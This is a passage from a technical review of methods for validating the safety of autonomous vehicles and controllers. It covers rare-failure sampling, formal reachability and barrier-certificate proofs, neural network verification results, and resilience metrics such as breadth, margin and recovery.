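where f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it succeeds. The ratio π/q is the run's weight.

For example, a sonar fault might occur once in 10,000 runs and cause failure half the time. If nothing else causes failure, the true failure probability is 0.00005. A tester with a budget of 1,000 runs switches the fault on in half of them. The fault is now 5,000 times as common as in real use, so each run with the fault has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. About 250 runs fail, and the estimate is

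250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005.

The standard error is about 5.5%. Random testing would need nearly 7 million runs to match it.

The best possible sampling distribution q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability in real use. Every run would then have a weight equal to the failure probability P, so a single run would give the right answer. The tester can't build this distribution, because calculating the weight requires already knowing P. Most of the methods below are ways to approximate it.

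### Failures that the tester never samples

The correction works only for failures that can occur in the tests. Suppose the vehicle's rudder also jams once in 10,000 runs, always causing failure. The true failure probability is then 0.00015. If the tester doesn't know about this fault and the simulated tests never include it, the estimate is still 0.00005, a third of the correct value. The standard error is also still about 5.5%, so the results don't show that a fault is missing.

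For the estimate to be right on average, q(x) must be above zero wherever a failure is possible in use. One safeguard is to draw some runs from the operational profile. If the 500 tests without the forced sonar fault come from that profile, the rudder can jam in them at its natural rate. The estimate is then right on average, and no run can have a weight above 2.

The estimate will still usually be too low, because there is only a 5% chance that the rudder jams in 500 ordinary runs. When it does, that one failure raises the estimate to about 0.002, nearly 14 times the true value, but the jump at least gives the tester a reason to investigate. If no unexpected failure occurs in the 500 runs, the tester can use the rule from the mileage calculations to conclude with 95% confidence that the missing failures have a probability below 3/500, or 0.6%. That limit is 40 times the true total, so the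 ordinary runs are likely to reveal common failures that the tester overlooked, but not rare ones.

Lipkis and Agogino tested importance sampling on a problem whose failure probability they could calculate. A simulated aircraft drifts in gusty wind and fails if it reaches the runway too far from the centre line. The probability of failure is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. They trained a search on 25,000 landings to find the likeliest gusts that cause failure, then ran 10 million more landings with gusts shifted towards those. Each step had a 5% chance of an ordinary gust instead.

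The estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low. Random testing would have taken about 2.5 trillion landings to produce one failure. But the standard error was 42% of the estimate, and estimates were consistently too low when the search had not finished learning. Mixing in ordinary gusts at every step also limits the weights only loosely. If gusts are ordinary 5% of the time, a single step can multiply the weight by up to 20, and ten steps by up to 10 trillion. Using only ordinary gusts in 5% of runs instead would cap the total weight at 20.

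### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. Five events that each have a probability of 0.1, given that the previous one has happened, have a combined probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000.

In the worked example with a 10-metre scatter, the sensor-placing vehicle has this failure probability in a current of about 0.74 metres per second. The tester runs a first batch at random, and the worst tenth of runs have errors above about 20 metres. To produce the next batch, the tester makes small random changes to the disturbances in those runs and keeps only the changed runs whose errors are still above 20 metres. This technique, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, preserves the correct relative probabilities. The worst tenth of the second batch exceed 31 metres. That level rises to 38 metres in the third batch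 and 45 in the fourth, and a tenth of the runs in the fifth batch exceed the 50-metre limit.

If the runs in each batch were independent, 4,500 per batch would give a standard error of about 10%, for a total of 22,500 runs instead of 10 million. In practice each run resembles the one it came from, so the tester needs more runs.

Subset simulation requires a continuous score, and it works best when serious failures develop out of milder ones. A large placement error may lead towards a larger one, but it does not help find a software crash that happens while the vehicle is on course. The method can also miss a kind of failure if few runs in the first batch lead towards it, because later batches may then contain no such runs.

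### Dense reinforcement learning

In traffic, the disturbances include every action of every nearby driver, and earlier importance sampling methods handled only short scenes with few vehicles. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues extended the approach to continuous driving. In their simulation, the surrounding cars nearly always behave like cars in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The researchers then weight each crash to correct for how much more likely the network made it.

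The network was hard to train because of the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues deleted the moments when no crash was close and joined the rest, so the network learned only from critical moments. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of all time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. The trained environment needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times more common in it than in ordinary traffic, but the number of runs fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted crashes can dominate an estimate.

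Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to estimate the crash rate as precisely as ordinary testing would with more than 20 million runs on each. The tests varied only the other vehicles' movements and the shape of the road, so the crash rates don't cover hazards such as bad weather.

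One experiment reproduced the problem of missing failures. When the network generated its own training data, crashes became much more frequent as training went on, but the weighted crash rate was too low. A tester therefore can't judge such a method by how many crashes it causes.

### Generating failures with diffusion models

An older way to learn q(x) is the cross-entropy method. As Corso and colleagues describe it, the tester draws a batch of runs, fits a simple distribution such as a bell curve to the ones closest to failure, draws the next batch from that distribution, and repeats. A simple distribution can fit poorly when a system fails in more than one way. For example, a pendulum balanced upright can fall left or right, and a single bell curve covering both kinds of disturbance puts much of its weight in the middle, where the pendulum stays up.

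Diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, can represent more complicated shapes. During training, an algorithm adds random noise to examples and the network learns to remove it. Starting from pure noise, the trained network can then produce new examples. Delecki and colleagues used one to produce sequences of disturbances:

1. Run a batch of random sequences and score each by how close it came to failure.
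2. Train the model to generate sequences with a given score.
3. Generate new sequences with scores between the current threshold and failure, and run them.
4. Move the threshold closer to failure, retrain the model on all the runs beyond it, and return to step 3.

The diffusion model was allowed 100,000 runs for the lunar lander, compared with 2 billion in the random benchmark. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the diffusion model produces examples of failure, while the benchmark also gives their probability.

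In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the method to varying starting positions. A simulated car crosses a junction while receiving noisy readings of another car's position and speed, and the model generates the noise. They trained a separate model for each direction the other car could come from. To check the results, they spent three weeks on a computer cluster collecting at least 1,000 random failures for each direction. Coverage, in the last column, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the variety in those failures the model reproduced.

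| Other car comes from | Random runs that fail | Generated runs that fail | Increase | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21% | 150,000 times | 0.80 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 430 times | 0.43 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 170 times | 0.78 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 6 times | 0.90 |

The southern result is impressive because random testing took 707 million runs to find 1,028 failures and the cross-entropy method found none. The benefit was much smaller for the northern approach, where the model made failures only six times more common after 90 hours of training. The cross-entropy method produced them more often there, though with much less variety.

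The western result is more worrying for a tester who wants a failure probability. The model missed more than half of the variety in the real failures, and weights cannot account for failures the model never generates. Wang and colleagues could see this only because they had failures from random testing to compare against. A tester would not have that comparison if the system failed too rarely for random testing.

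### A commercial driverless lorry

Most of these experiments used simple driving programs that fail fairly easily. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues, working with the trucking company Torc Robotics, reported the first use of AST and diffusion-based sampling on commercial driving software in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of a lorry while random errors distort the lorry's estimate of the car's position. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40% of random runs, while the commercial software did not crash in any.

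They trained each method on 1,000 runs and then evaluated it.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

AST caused collisions at a far higher rate than the diffusion model, but nearly all of them followed one pattern and required much less likely errors. The diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied, and the errors involved were about as likely as those in random runs. Warner and colleagues judged that four of the nine were unavoidable, because the lorry would have had to brake harder than it physically could. The other five came from faults in the planning software, which are what a developer is looking for.

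Principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding common patterns, reduced 300 collisions found by adaptive stress testing (AST) to three typical sequences of errors. Replaying those sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested. The sequences give engineers a few reproducible cases to study and show that errors along the road matter more than errors across it.

Despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues did not weight the collisions to calculate a failure probability. The 2,000 random runs without a collision show only that this probability is below about 0.15%, at 95% confidence and under the assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues set those errors at the largest size that a safety requirement would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor, and argue that a lorry whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe.

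That argument covers the size of the errors but not their timing. The model draws a new error at each time step, independently of the last. Under such a model, the chance that ten errors in a row all fall more than one standard deviation to the left is about one in 100 million. If a badly aligned sensor makes the same error throughout a run, the chance is 16%. An estimate of a rare failure's probability can therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude even when the sampling is flawless. Lipkis and Agogino warn that ignoring even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure impossible to discover.

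### What practitioners think

Song, Nouri and colleagues reviewed 17 studies on testing driverless cars and presented the review to 21 practitioners at one carmaker, who found most of the methods relevant (*From Research to Practice*, May 2026). The company already used techniques similar to subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo, but the practitioners said the large number of parameters in a traffic scenario limited these techniques.

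Realism was their most consistent concern. They questioned two reinforcement learning methods that search for requirement violations, because a program rewarded only for causing a violation may produce traffic that would never occur. They generally preferred methods that learn from recorded driving or restrict how other road users can behave. This supports including likelihood in the search, as AST does, provided the probabilities come from good data.

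The practitioners also liked an approach closer to boundary mapping. It uses a car's braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest situations the car could physically handle, then tests whether the software can handle them. Like Mullins, the practitioners said that software versions differ most clearly near such limits. The method needs no probabilities and excludes crashes that nobody could have prevented.

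Some obstacles were more mundane. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that its engineers can't freely alter, and several methods need a chain of separate tools that would be hard to fit into existing work. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods. That seems reasonable, since published studies use different simulators, driving programs and definitions of failure. Song and colleagues gathered these views from workshop discussions at a single company, not from trials of the methods.

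Before seeing any studies, a smaller group at the company had rated 12 open questions about testing. Two tied for first place, and one of them was how to argue that testing is complete when a single neural network does the driving. Sixteen of the 17 studies were about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one addressed completeness. Its method covered the scenarios in recorded driving more systematically but could not show that none were missing.

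## The case for proving a safe region

Testing can miss a kind of failure no matter how many runs a tester samples. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. If an engineer can prove that a vehicle never fails within some region of the test space, and the operator can keep it there, neither needs to know exactly where the failure boundary lies.

The assumptions usually include a limit on each disturbance. In the worked example, the sensor-placing vehicle's average error is 10 metres for every metre per second of current. If random effects could never add more than 30 metres, the error would stay within the 50-metre limit in any current up to 2 metres per second. Most systems need more complex arguments because their controllers keep reacting to what has just happened.

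### A braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it at 6 m/s², but wind, slope and road surface can raise or lower that by up to 1 m/s² from moment to moment, so the deceleration is always between 5 and 7 m/s².

Reachability analysis computes every state a system could enter. After one second, the car's speed is between 13 and 15 metres per second and it has travelled between 16.5 and 17.5 metres. After two seconds, its speed is between 6 and 10 metres per second and it has travelled between 26 and 30 metres. The car stops after 28.6 metres at best and 40 metres at worst, so no permitted disturbance can make it hit the obstacle.

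Few systems have such simple formulas, so verification tools instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain every reachable state. For the car, a crude method assumes that it travels through each time step at the speed it had when the step began. With one-second steps, the car appears to travel up to 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 metres. This result is inconclusive because the apparent collision may be due only to the approximation. With steps of a tenth of a second, the figure falls to 41 metres, which proves that the car is safe, but the calculation needs ten times as many steps.

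*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) surveys other methods that model the disturbance as an opponent in a game and compute which starting states are safe against its best strategy.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing any paths. It is a function of the system's state that is zero or negative in every starting state, is positive in every dangerous state, and never increases as the system moves. The system therefore cannot reach a dangerous state, because the function would have to rise above zero.

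For a car with speed v and remaining gap d, one such function is the worst-case stopping distance minus the gap:

B = v²/10 − d.

At the start, B = 40 − 45 = −5. In a collision, d is zero and the car is still moving, so B is positive. While the car brakes with deceleration a, B changes at the rate v(1 − a/5). This rate is never positive because a is at least 5, so B cannot rise from −5 to a positive value, and the car cannot collide. The same argument proves safety for every starting state in which the gap is at least v²/10.

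Finding a suitable function is the hard part. As *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains, engineers usually choose a template, such as polynomials of a certain degree, and search within it for a function that meets the conditions. The search can fail even when the system is safe, because the template is too simple. One remedy is to use several functions together instead of one. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) cites a result that every safe system without randomness has a barrier certificate, though it may still be hard to find.

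### When disturbances have no limit

Engineers often model disturbances with a bell curve, which has no upper limit. Every state is then reachable with some probability, so absolute safety is impossible to prove. With the 10-metre scatter used earlier, the sensor-placing vehicle fails on about 0.13% of runs in a current of 2 metres per second.

The guarantee becomes an upper bound on the probability of failure. The engineer looks for a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and has an expected value that rises by at most c at each step. The chance of reaching danger within T steps is then at most

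B(x₀) + cT,

where x₀ is the starting state.

Suppose an underwater vehicle must stay within 10 metres of a target. At each step, its controller halves its distance e from the target, and then a random push with a standard deviation of 1 metre moves it again. If the vehicle starts on target, the function e²/100 gives a bound of 10% on the chance of failure within ten steps, while exp((e² − 100)/4) gives a bound of about 7 in 100 billion. Both bounds are valid, but the true probability is below one in 10¹⁶. A high bound may therefore result from a poor choice of function rather than an unsafe vehicle.

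Dynamic programming can calculate the probability itself by working back from the last step, but *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes barrier certificates as more tractable.

### Guarantees based on samples

All these proofs require equations for the system, which someone testing a black box doesn't have. The alternative is a statistical guarantee based on observed runs. *LUCID* (2025), for instance, treats the system's controller as a black box and uses a finite set of observations to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe.

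Many such guarantees are "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and involve two probabilities. The first, ε, is a limit on how often the system fails. The second, β, is the chance that the tester drew a misleading sample and the limit is wrong. If N independent runs all succeed, the tester can state the limit ε with confidence 1 − β, where

N ≈ ln(1/β) / ε.

With β = 0.05, this is the rule used earlier for failure-free mileage. To claim a failure probability below 0.3%, the tester needs 1,000 successful runs at β = 0.05 and 4,600 at β = 0.000001. That smaller β makes a misleading sample 50,000 times less likely with only 4.6 times as many runs, but lowering the failure limit tenfold takes ten times as many. A test can therefore have a very small β even when its failure limit is still too high for use.

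A PAC guarantee also allows failures that a proof would rule out. Like the overall failure rate, ε is an average over starting states, so the system could fail every time from a small group of them.

### Certifying a set of starting states

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, April 2026) combines the two approaches. An engineer first uses a simplified model to compute a set of starting states from which the system should succeed. The method then estimates how often the system fails when it starts from those states in a more detailed simulation.

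To find the failures, the method searches for the boundary with a Gaussian process, as the mapping methods do, and picks some tests at random. It then draws a simple shape around the predicted failures and takes a share α of its final samples from inside that shape. The others come from the operational profile. Importance sampling corrects for the extra failures, and the mixture keeps every weight below W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

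Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted failure rate in the sample and V is the variance of the weighted results. Good targeting reduces V, which brings the limit closer to the estimate.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a car that must brake to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. They computed the safe set for a deceleration of 8 m/s², then simulated a car that managed only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of starting states in the "safe" set led to a collision, nearly all in a thin strip along its edge that random sampling would rarely hit. As the number of samples grew, the method's limit on the failure probability approached the true value faster than a standard limit based on random sampling.

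The second test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, described by 12 state variables. It had to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres throughout a five-second flight. With a million samples and β = 0.000001, the new method gave a limit of 1.38% and the standard method gave 1.43%, compared with a true figure of about 1.37%. The improvement was small, partly because these failures were not very rare and partly because the shape around the predicted failures missed some of them. The limit was still valid because 85% of the samples came from the operational profile.

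A failure probability of 1.38% would be unacceptable for most aircraft. The method measures how far a set falls short of the safety claimed for it, and an engineer who finds the result too high must compute a better set.

### Neural network controllers in 2026

Neural networks are hard to verify because their formulas contain thousands or millions of simple nonlinear steps. The leading tools enclose each step between straight lines, then combine these bounds to calculate a range that must contain the network's output. If the range is too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, as with the shorter time steps for the braking car.

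An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. The 2025 edition had 16 main benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition had 24, with 3,373 separate problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled almost as many. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

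The size of a network is a poor guide to the strength of the property that a tool tries to prove about it.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Small changes to one image don't change its label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice to turn meets stated rules |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | From any safe state in the certified set, the system stays safe |
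| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | The quadrotor settles into a stable state |

The property for the largest network is the narrowest and covers only images very close to one example. The properties closest to a proof of safe operation are for tiny networks with at most six inputs.

Proofs are harder when a controller's output affects its next input, because the approximations accumulate from step to step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on 12 such problems. Each required the system to reach a goal and avoid danger. In four of them, the system did not meet the requirement. CLIPPER proved that the system met it in six of the other eight, more than any tool it was compared with.

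The largest systems the new tool proved safe have six state variables. One is an adaptive cruise control, which it verified over 50 time steps in half a second, compared with ten seconds for the fastest earlier tool. None of the tools could verify a quadrotor with 12 variables or a docking spacecraft with only four, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. The proofs cover only a version of each system that moves in discrete steps, and the continuous system may behave differently between steps.

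### Proofs about software

Proofs about ordinary program code have advanced much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

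These proofs concern what the code does inside a computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs, given inputs under 64 megabytes and running on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, each program exits normally, without a memory error or failed internal check.

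A proof that a car's braking software has no memory errors would rule out one cause of accidents, but the same could be proved of a program that never applies the brakes. To prove that the car stops in time, an engineer needs a model of the brakes, the road and the sensors as well as the code.

### If the model is wrong

If the road is icy, the car might slow at only 3 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² that the proof assumed. From 20 m/s it would then need 67 metres to stop, and it would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s. The mathematics is still correct, but its braking assumption doesn't hold on this road.

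Verification tools often calculate with exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues had to write special competition rules for cases so close to the limit that rounding could change the verdict. The tools can also be faulty. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or reported a failure without a valid example of it, although the winner did so only once.

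One response is to check the assumptions during operation. A monitor in the car could compare its actual deceleration with the assumed range. If it detected the ice from wheel slip during ordinary braking, it could limit the car to 16 metres per second, a speed from which the car can stop within 45 metres even if it decelerates at only 3 m/s². *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) cites work by Mitsch and Platzer on this general kind of monitoring, which they call verified runtime validation.

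A monitor helps only if it warns early enough. It can't measure a patch of ice that the car has not yet reached. It also depends on its own sensors, so an engineer must either extend the proof to cover sensor errors or accept them as a remaining risk.

### If the safe region is too small

An engineer can guard against a wrong model by assuming worse disturbances, but this shrinks the safe region. If the proof allows for ice everywhere, the car travelling at 20 metres per second must keep a gap of 67 metres, even on dry roads. In busy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

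Proofs about neural networks can cover very small regions. One competition benchmark concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another includes a classifier that labels 57% of its test images correctly. A verification tool could prove for only 35% that slight changes to the pixels would never cause an error. For most of the other correctly labelled images, the tool found a slight change that causes an error. It ran out of time on only about 1% of the images, so the share of proofs is small mainly because the network is fragile.

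A small region can still be useful as a fallback. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that a controller could pursue other goals, such as passenger comfort, as long as it stays within the safe set. Suppose a neural network drives the car and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², while a simple monitor checks the gap every tenth of a second. At 20 metres per second, the monitor must apply the brakes once the gap falls to about 43 metres. This allows for the distance the car covers and the speed it gains before the next check. The engineer then needs a proof only for the monitor, the sensors and the brakes, however large the network is.

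The case for a verified fallback controller is most convincing when a simple safe action is always available. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so its fallback controller is much harder to verify.

### If "safe" is hard to specify

A car that never moves satisfies the requirement to avoid collisions. The problems that Akinwande and colleagues used also require the system to reach a goal, which rules out this solution. But four of the 12 requirements were false, which shows how easily people can misjudge what a system does, even in a small benchmark.

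Perception is harder to specify. An engineer can define a collision as a gap of zero, but nobody can list every combination of pixels that shows a pedestrian. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) names the limited range of properties that engineers can express as one of the main challenges in verifying neural networks. One competition benchmark, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, avoids the problem by adding a second network that generates the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof then covers every view that this network can generate, but a real camera may capture views that it cannot.

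Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Advocates of proof can reply that every kind of testing also needs a definition of failure, and that writing one precisely often exposes mistakes. They can also prove that a system meets the requirements that are easy to state, such as keeping a minimum gap, and leave the rest to testing. One advantage of testing is that a person watching a run may notice bad behaviour that nobody thought to forbid.

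## The case for measuring breadth, margin and recovery

A proof covers only the disturbances its assumptions allow, and a search for rare failures can find only those its simulator can produce. Resilience engineering, a school of safety research, starts from the view that nobody can list every way a complex system will fail. Its advocates want testers to measure how well the system copes when something goes wrong, whatever the cause.

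Engineers usually draw up their list of faults through failure modes and effects analysis. They write down how each part might fail, what would follow, and how likely and serious that would be. Hulse and Irshad (2022), in *Synthetic Fault Mode Generation for Resilience Analysis and Failure Mechanism Discovery*, point out that such a list depends on what the designer already knows and works best for redesigning a system that has an operating record. A new vehicle has no such record. Faults also combine, and ten parts with five possible states each have nearly 10 million combinations, even without considering when the faults occur.

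Testing how a system responds to a fault takes fewer test cases than testing every possible cause. A vehicle's sonar may go silent because of a broken cable, a flooded housing or a software crash, but in each case the navigation program stops receiving a signal. A test that cuts off the sonar signal therefore covers all three causes and others nobody has thought of. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, call this approach threat-agnostic because the analyst follows the system's performance rather than the particular shock.

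### From counting failures to coping with them

Older safety engineering tries to make failures as rare as reasonably practical. *Resilience Engineering*, an introduction from the University of St Andrews, contrasts this with the newer view of safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions.

Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, argues that resilience can't be measured by counting accidents because it is something a system does. *RAG* introduces Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid, which instead assesses a system's abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. The grid suits an airline or a hospital better than a single vehicle, because an hour's test can show whether a vehicle notices a fault and responds to it, but seldom whether it learns.

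Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, separates four meanings of the word:

- rebound, the return to normal after a shock
- robustness
- graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, when a surprise pushes a system past its limits
- sustained adaptability, the capacity to keep adapting as conditions evolve

Breadth and margin measure robustness, and recovery measures rebound. A tester can study graceful extensibility by watching how performance declines beyond the margin, but sustained adaptability would take years to observe. Breadth and margin rely on the failure probability p(x), which testers estimate by counting outcomes, so they are a compromise between Hollnagel's position and the older one.

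### Breadth

Breadth is the share of the operational profile in which the failure probability stays below a limit ℓ:

breadth(ℓ) = ∫ π(x) dx, over all x where p(x) < ℓ.

Suppose the sensor-placing vehicle meets every current from 0 to 5 metres per second equally often, and the operator accepts a failure probability of up to 5%. With a 10-metre scatter in its placement errors, the vehicle's failure probability stays within that limit in currents up to about 3.4 metres per second, so its breadth is 67%. Cutting the scatter to 2 metres raises the breadth to 93%.

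Measuring breadth can distinguish between systems that have the same overall failure rate. For example, vehicle A might fail on 1% of its runs in all conditions, while vehicle B also fails on 1% of its runs overall, but only in strong currents.

| Limit on failure probability | A | B, strong currents 1% of the time | B, strong currents 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 99% | 90% |
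| 2% | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The table also shows an obvious weakness. B looks far better than A with a limit of 0.5% and slightly worse with a limit of 2%, so a developer who picks the limit after the test can pick the winner. One remedy is to take the limit from the operator's requirements beforehand. Another is to report breadth at every limit. The resulting curve also contains the overall failure rate, because

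overall failure rate = ∫₀¹ (1 − breadth(ℓ)) dℓ.

For A, the quantity in brackets is 1 up to a limit of 1% and 0 beyond it, so the average is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. For B, it is 0.01 at every limit, so the average is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The averages are the same, but the curves have different shapes.

Measuring breadth directly takes many test runs. The rule for failure-free tests requires about 600 successful runs to show that p(x) is below 0.5% under one set of conditions, and about 150 to show that it is below 2%. A tester who has to cover many conditions will need a surrogate model to pool results.

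### Margin

Margin is the distance from normal conditions, x₀, to the nearest point on the failure boundary:

margin = min ‖x − x₀‖, over all x where p(x) = c.

If the normal current is 2 metres per second and the vehicle has a 10-metre scatter, the margin is 1.4 metres per second for c = 0.05 and 0.7 for c = 0.01. To measure the margin, a tester needs to find only the nearest part of the boundary, which can take far fewer runs than mapping the whole boundary. However, the search may miss a small failure region closer to normal conditions.

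When more than one condition can vary, which point on the failure boundary is nearest depends on the units. Suppose the vehicle would reach its boundary if the current rose by 1.4 metres per second, or if an obstacle lay 100 metres closer to its path. If the obstacle's position is measured in metres, the change in current is smaller, because 1.4 is less than 100. If the position is measured in kilometres, the change in position is smaller, because 0.1 is less than 1.4.

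The usual response is to divide each change by the standard deviation of the quantity being changed. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres per second for the current and 25 metres for the obstacle's position, the boundary is 2.8 standard deviations away in current and 4 in position. These distances don't depend on the units. If both quantities are normally distributed, they also imply that the current will be too strong on about 0.26% of missions and the obstacle too close on about 0.003%.

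The distance from normal needs a further correction when conditions vary together. Strong currents and high waves, for example, tend to come on the same days. If their correlation is 0.8, a day when both are two standard deviations above normal is fairly ordinary, but a day when the current is two standard deviations above normal and the waves are two below is very rare. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account, puts the first day 2.1 units from normal and the second 6.3. Without the correction, both would be 2.8 units away. These corrections require data on how conditions vary in use, and for a new environment the tester may have to guess.

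Margin doesn't measure what happens beyond the boundary. Mullins and colleagues look for boundaries where a small change in the environment can make a vehicle fail. In Woods's terms, a system that collapses so suddenly is brittle, but whether a gradual decline is better depends on the user. As the current rises from 4.5 to 5.5 metres per second, the sensor-placing vehicle with the 2-metre scatter goes from almost certain success to almost certain failure, while with the 10-metre scatter its failure probability rises only from 31% to 69%. The gradual decline is better for a vehicle already in a current of 5.5 metres per second, but the sharp boundary is better for an operator who can keep the vehicle out of such currents.

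### Recovery

In 2003, Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a way to measure how communities recover from earthquakes. They plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure over time, with 100% as full performance. The curve drops when the earthquake strikes and rises as repairs proceed, so the lost performance is a roughly triangular area between the curve and the 100% line.

Testers can apply the same idea to a vehicle. If q(t) is performance at time t as a fraction of full performance, then over a period T after the disturbance

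recovery = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt.

*Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (Bychkov, 2026) uses the same form and caps q(t) at 1, so better-than-normal performance at one moment cannot offset a loss at another.

Suppose a fault cuts a survey vehicle's speed to 40% of normal, and the speed returns steadily to normal over ten minutes. The vehicle loses an average of 30% of its normal speed during those ten minutes, which is equivalent to losing three minutes' work. Its score over an hour is therefore 57/60 = 0.95. If a fault permanently cuts its speed to 90% of normal, the vehicle loses six minutes' work over the same hour and scores 0.90.

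| Disturbance | Lowest performance | Recovery over 20 minutes | Recovery over 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop to 40%, steady return over 10 minutes | 40% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lasting drop to 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Complete stop for 3 minutes | 0% | 0.85 | 0.95 |

A single score therefore doesn't show the depth of a failure. The drop to 40% and the complete stop have the same score, although a vehicle that stops for three minutes might drift onto rocks. The ranking also depends on the period measured, and it changes at exactly 30 minutes. The lasting drop has the best score over 20 minutes and the worst over 60.

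The remedy is to report resilience as several numbers. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) defines separate measures for the largest deviation, how quickly it dies away, and the total impact. *RESMETRIC* (2025) presents a free program that calculates resilience measures from any performance curve on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even recovery time can be ambiguous. If performance returns to 95% after eight minutes and to 100% after 30, one analyst may call the recovery time eight minutes and another 30. Strzoda and colleagues trained machine-learning models to mark the stages of a performance curve consistently, using simulated wireless networks in which up to three of four transmitters failed for 20 or 40 seconds. The best models' errors in the overall resilience measures were below 1% on new network runs. The errors ranged from 1.7% to 9.6% on simulated airport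 traffic in severe weather, which was not part of the training. Automatic labels make comparisons fairer, but they still depend on how the training data defined each stage.

### Running a resilience test

A resilience test starts with choosing the disturbances. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) lists three sources: natural failures of hardware or software, deliberate attacks, and unexpected inputs from people or surroundings. The tester then introduces the chosen disturbances while the system runs, a technique called fault injection.

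*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each fault by its type, the condition that triggers it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it is expected to cause. For the sensor-placing vehicle, one fault might be a complete loss of sonar for 20 seconds, starting when it is 100 metres from an obstacle, with collision as the expected hazard.

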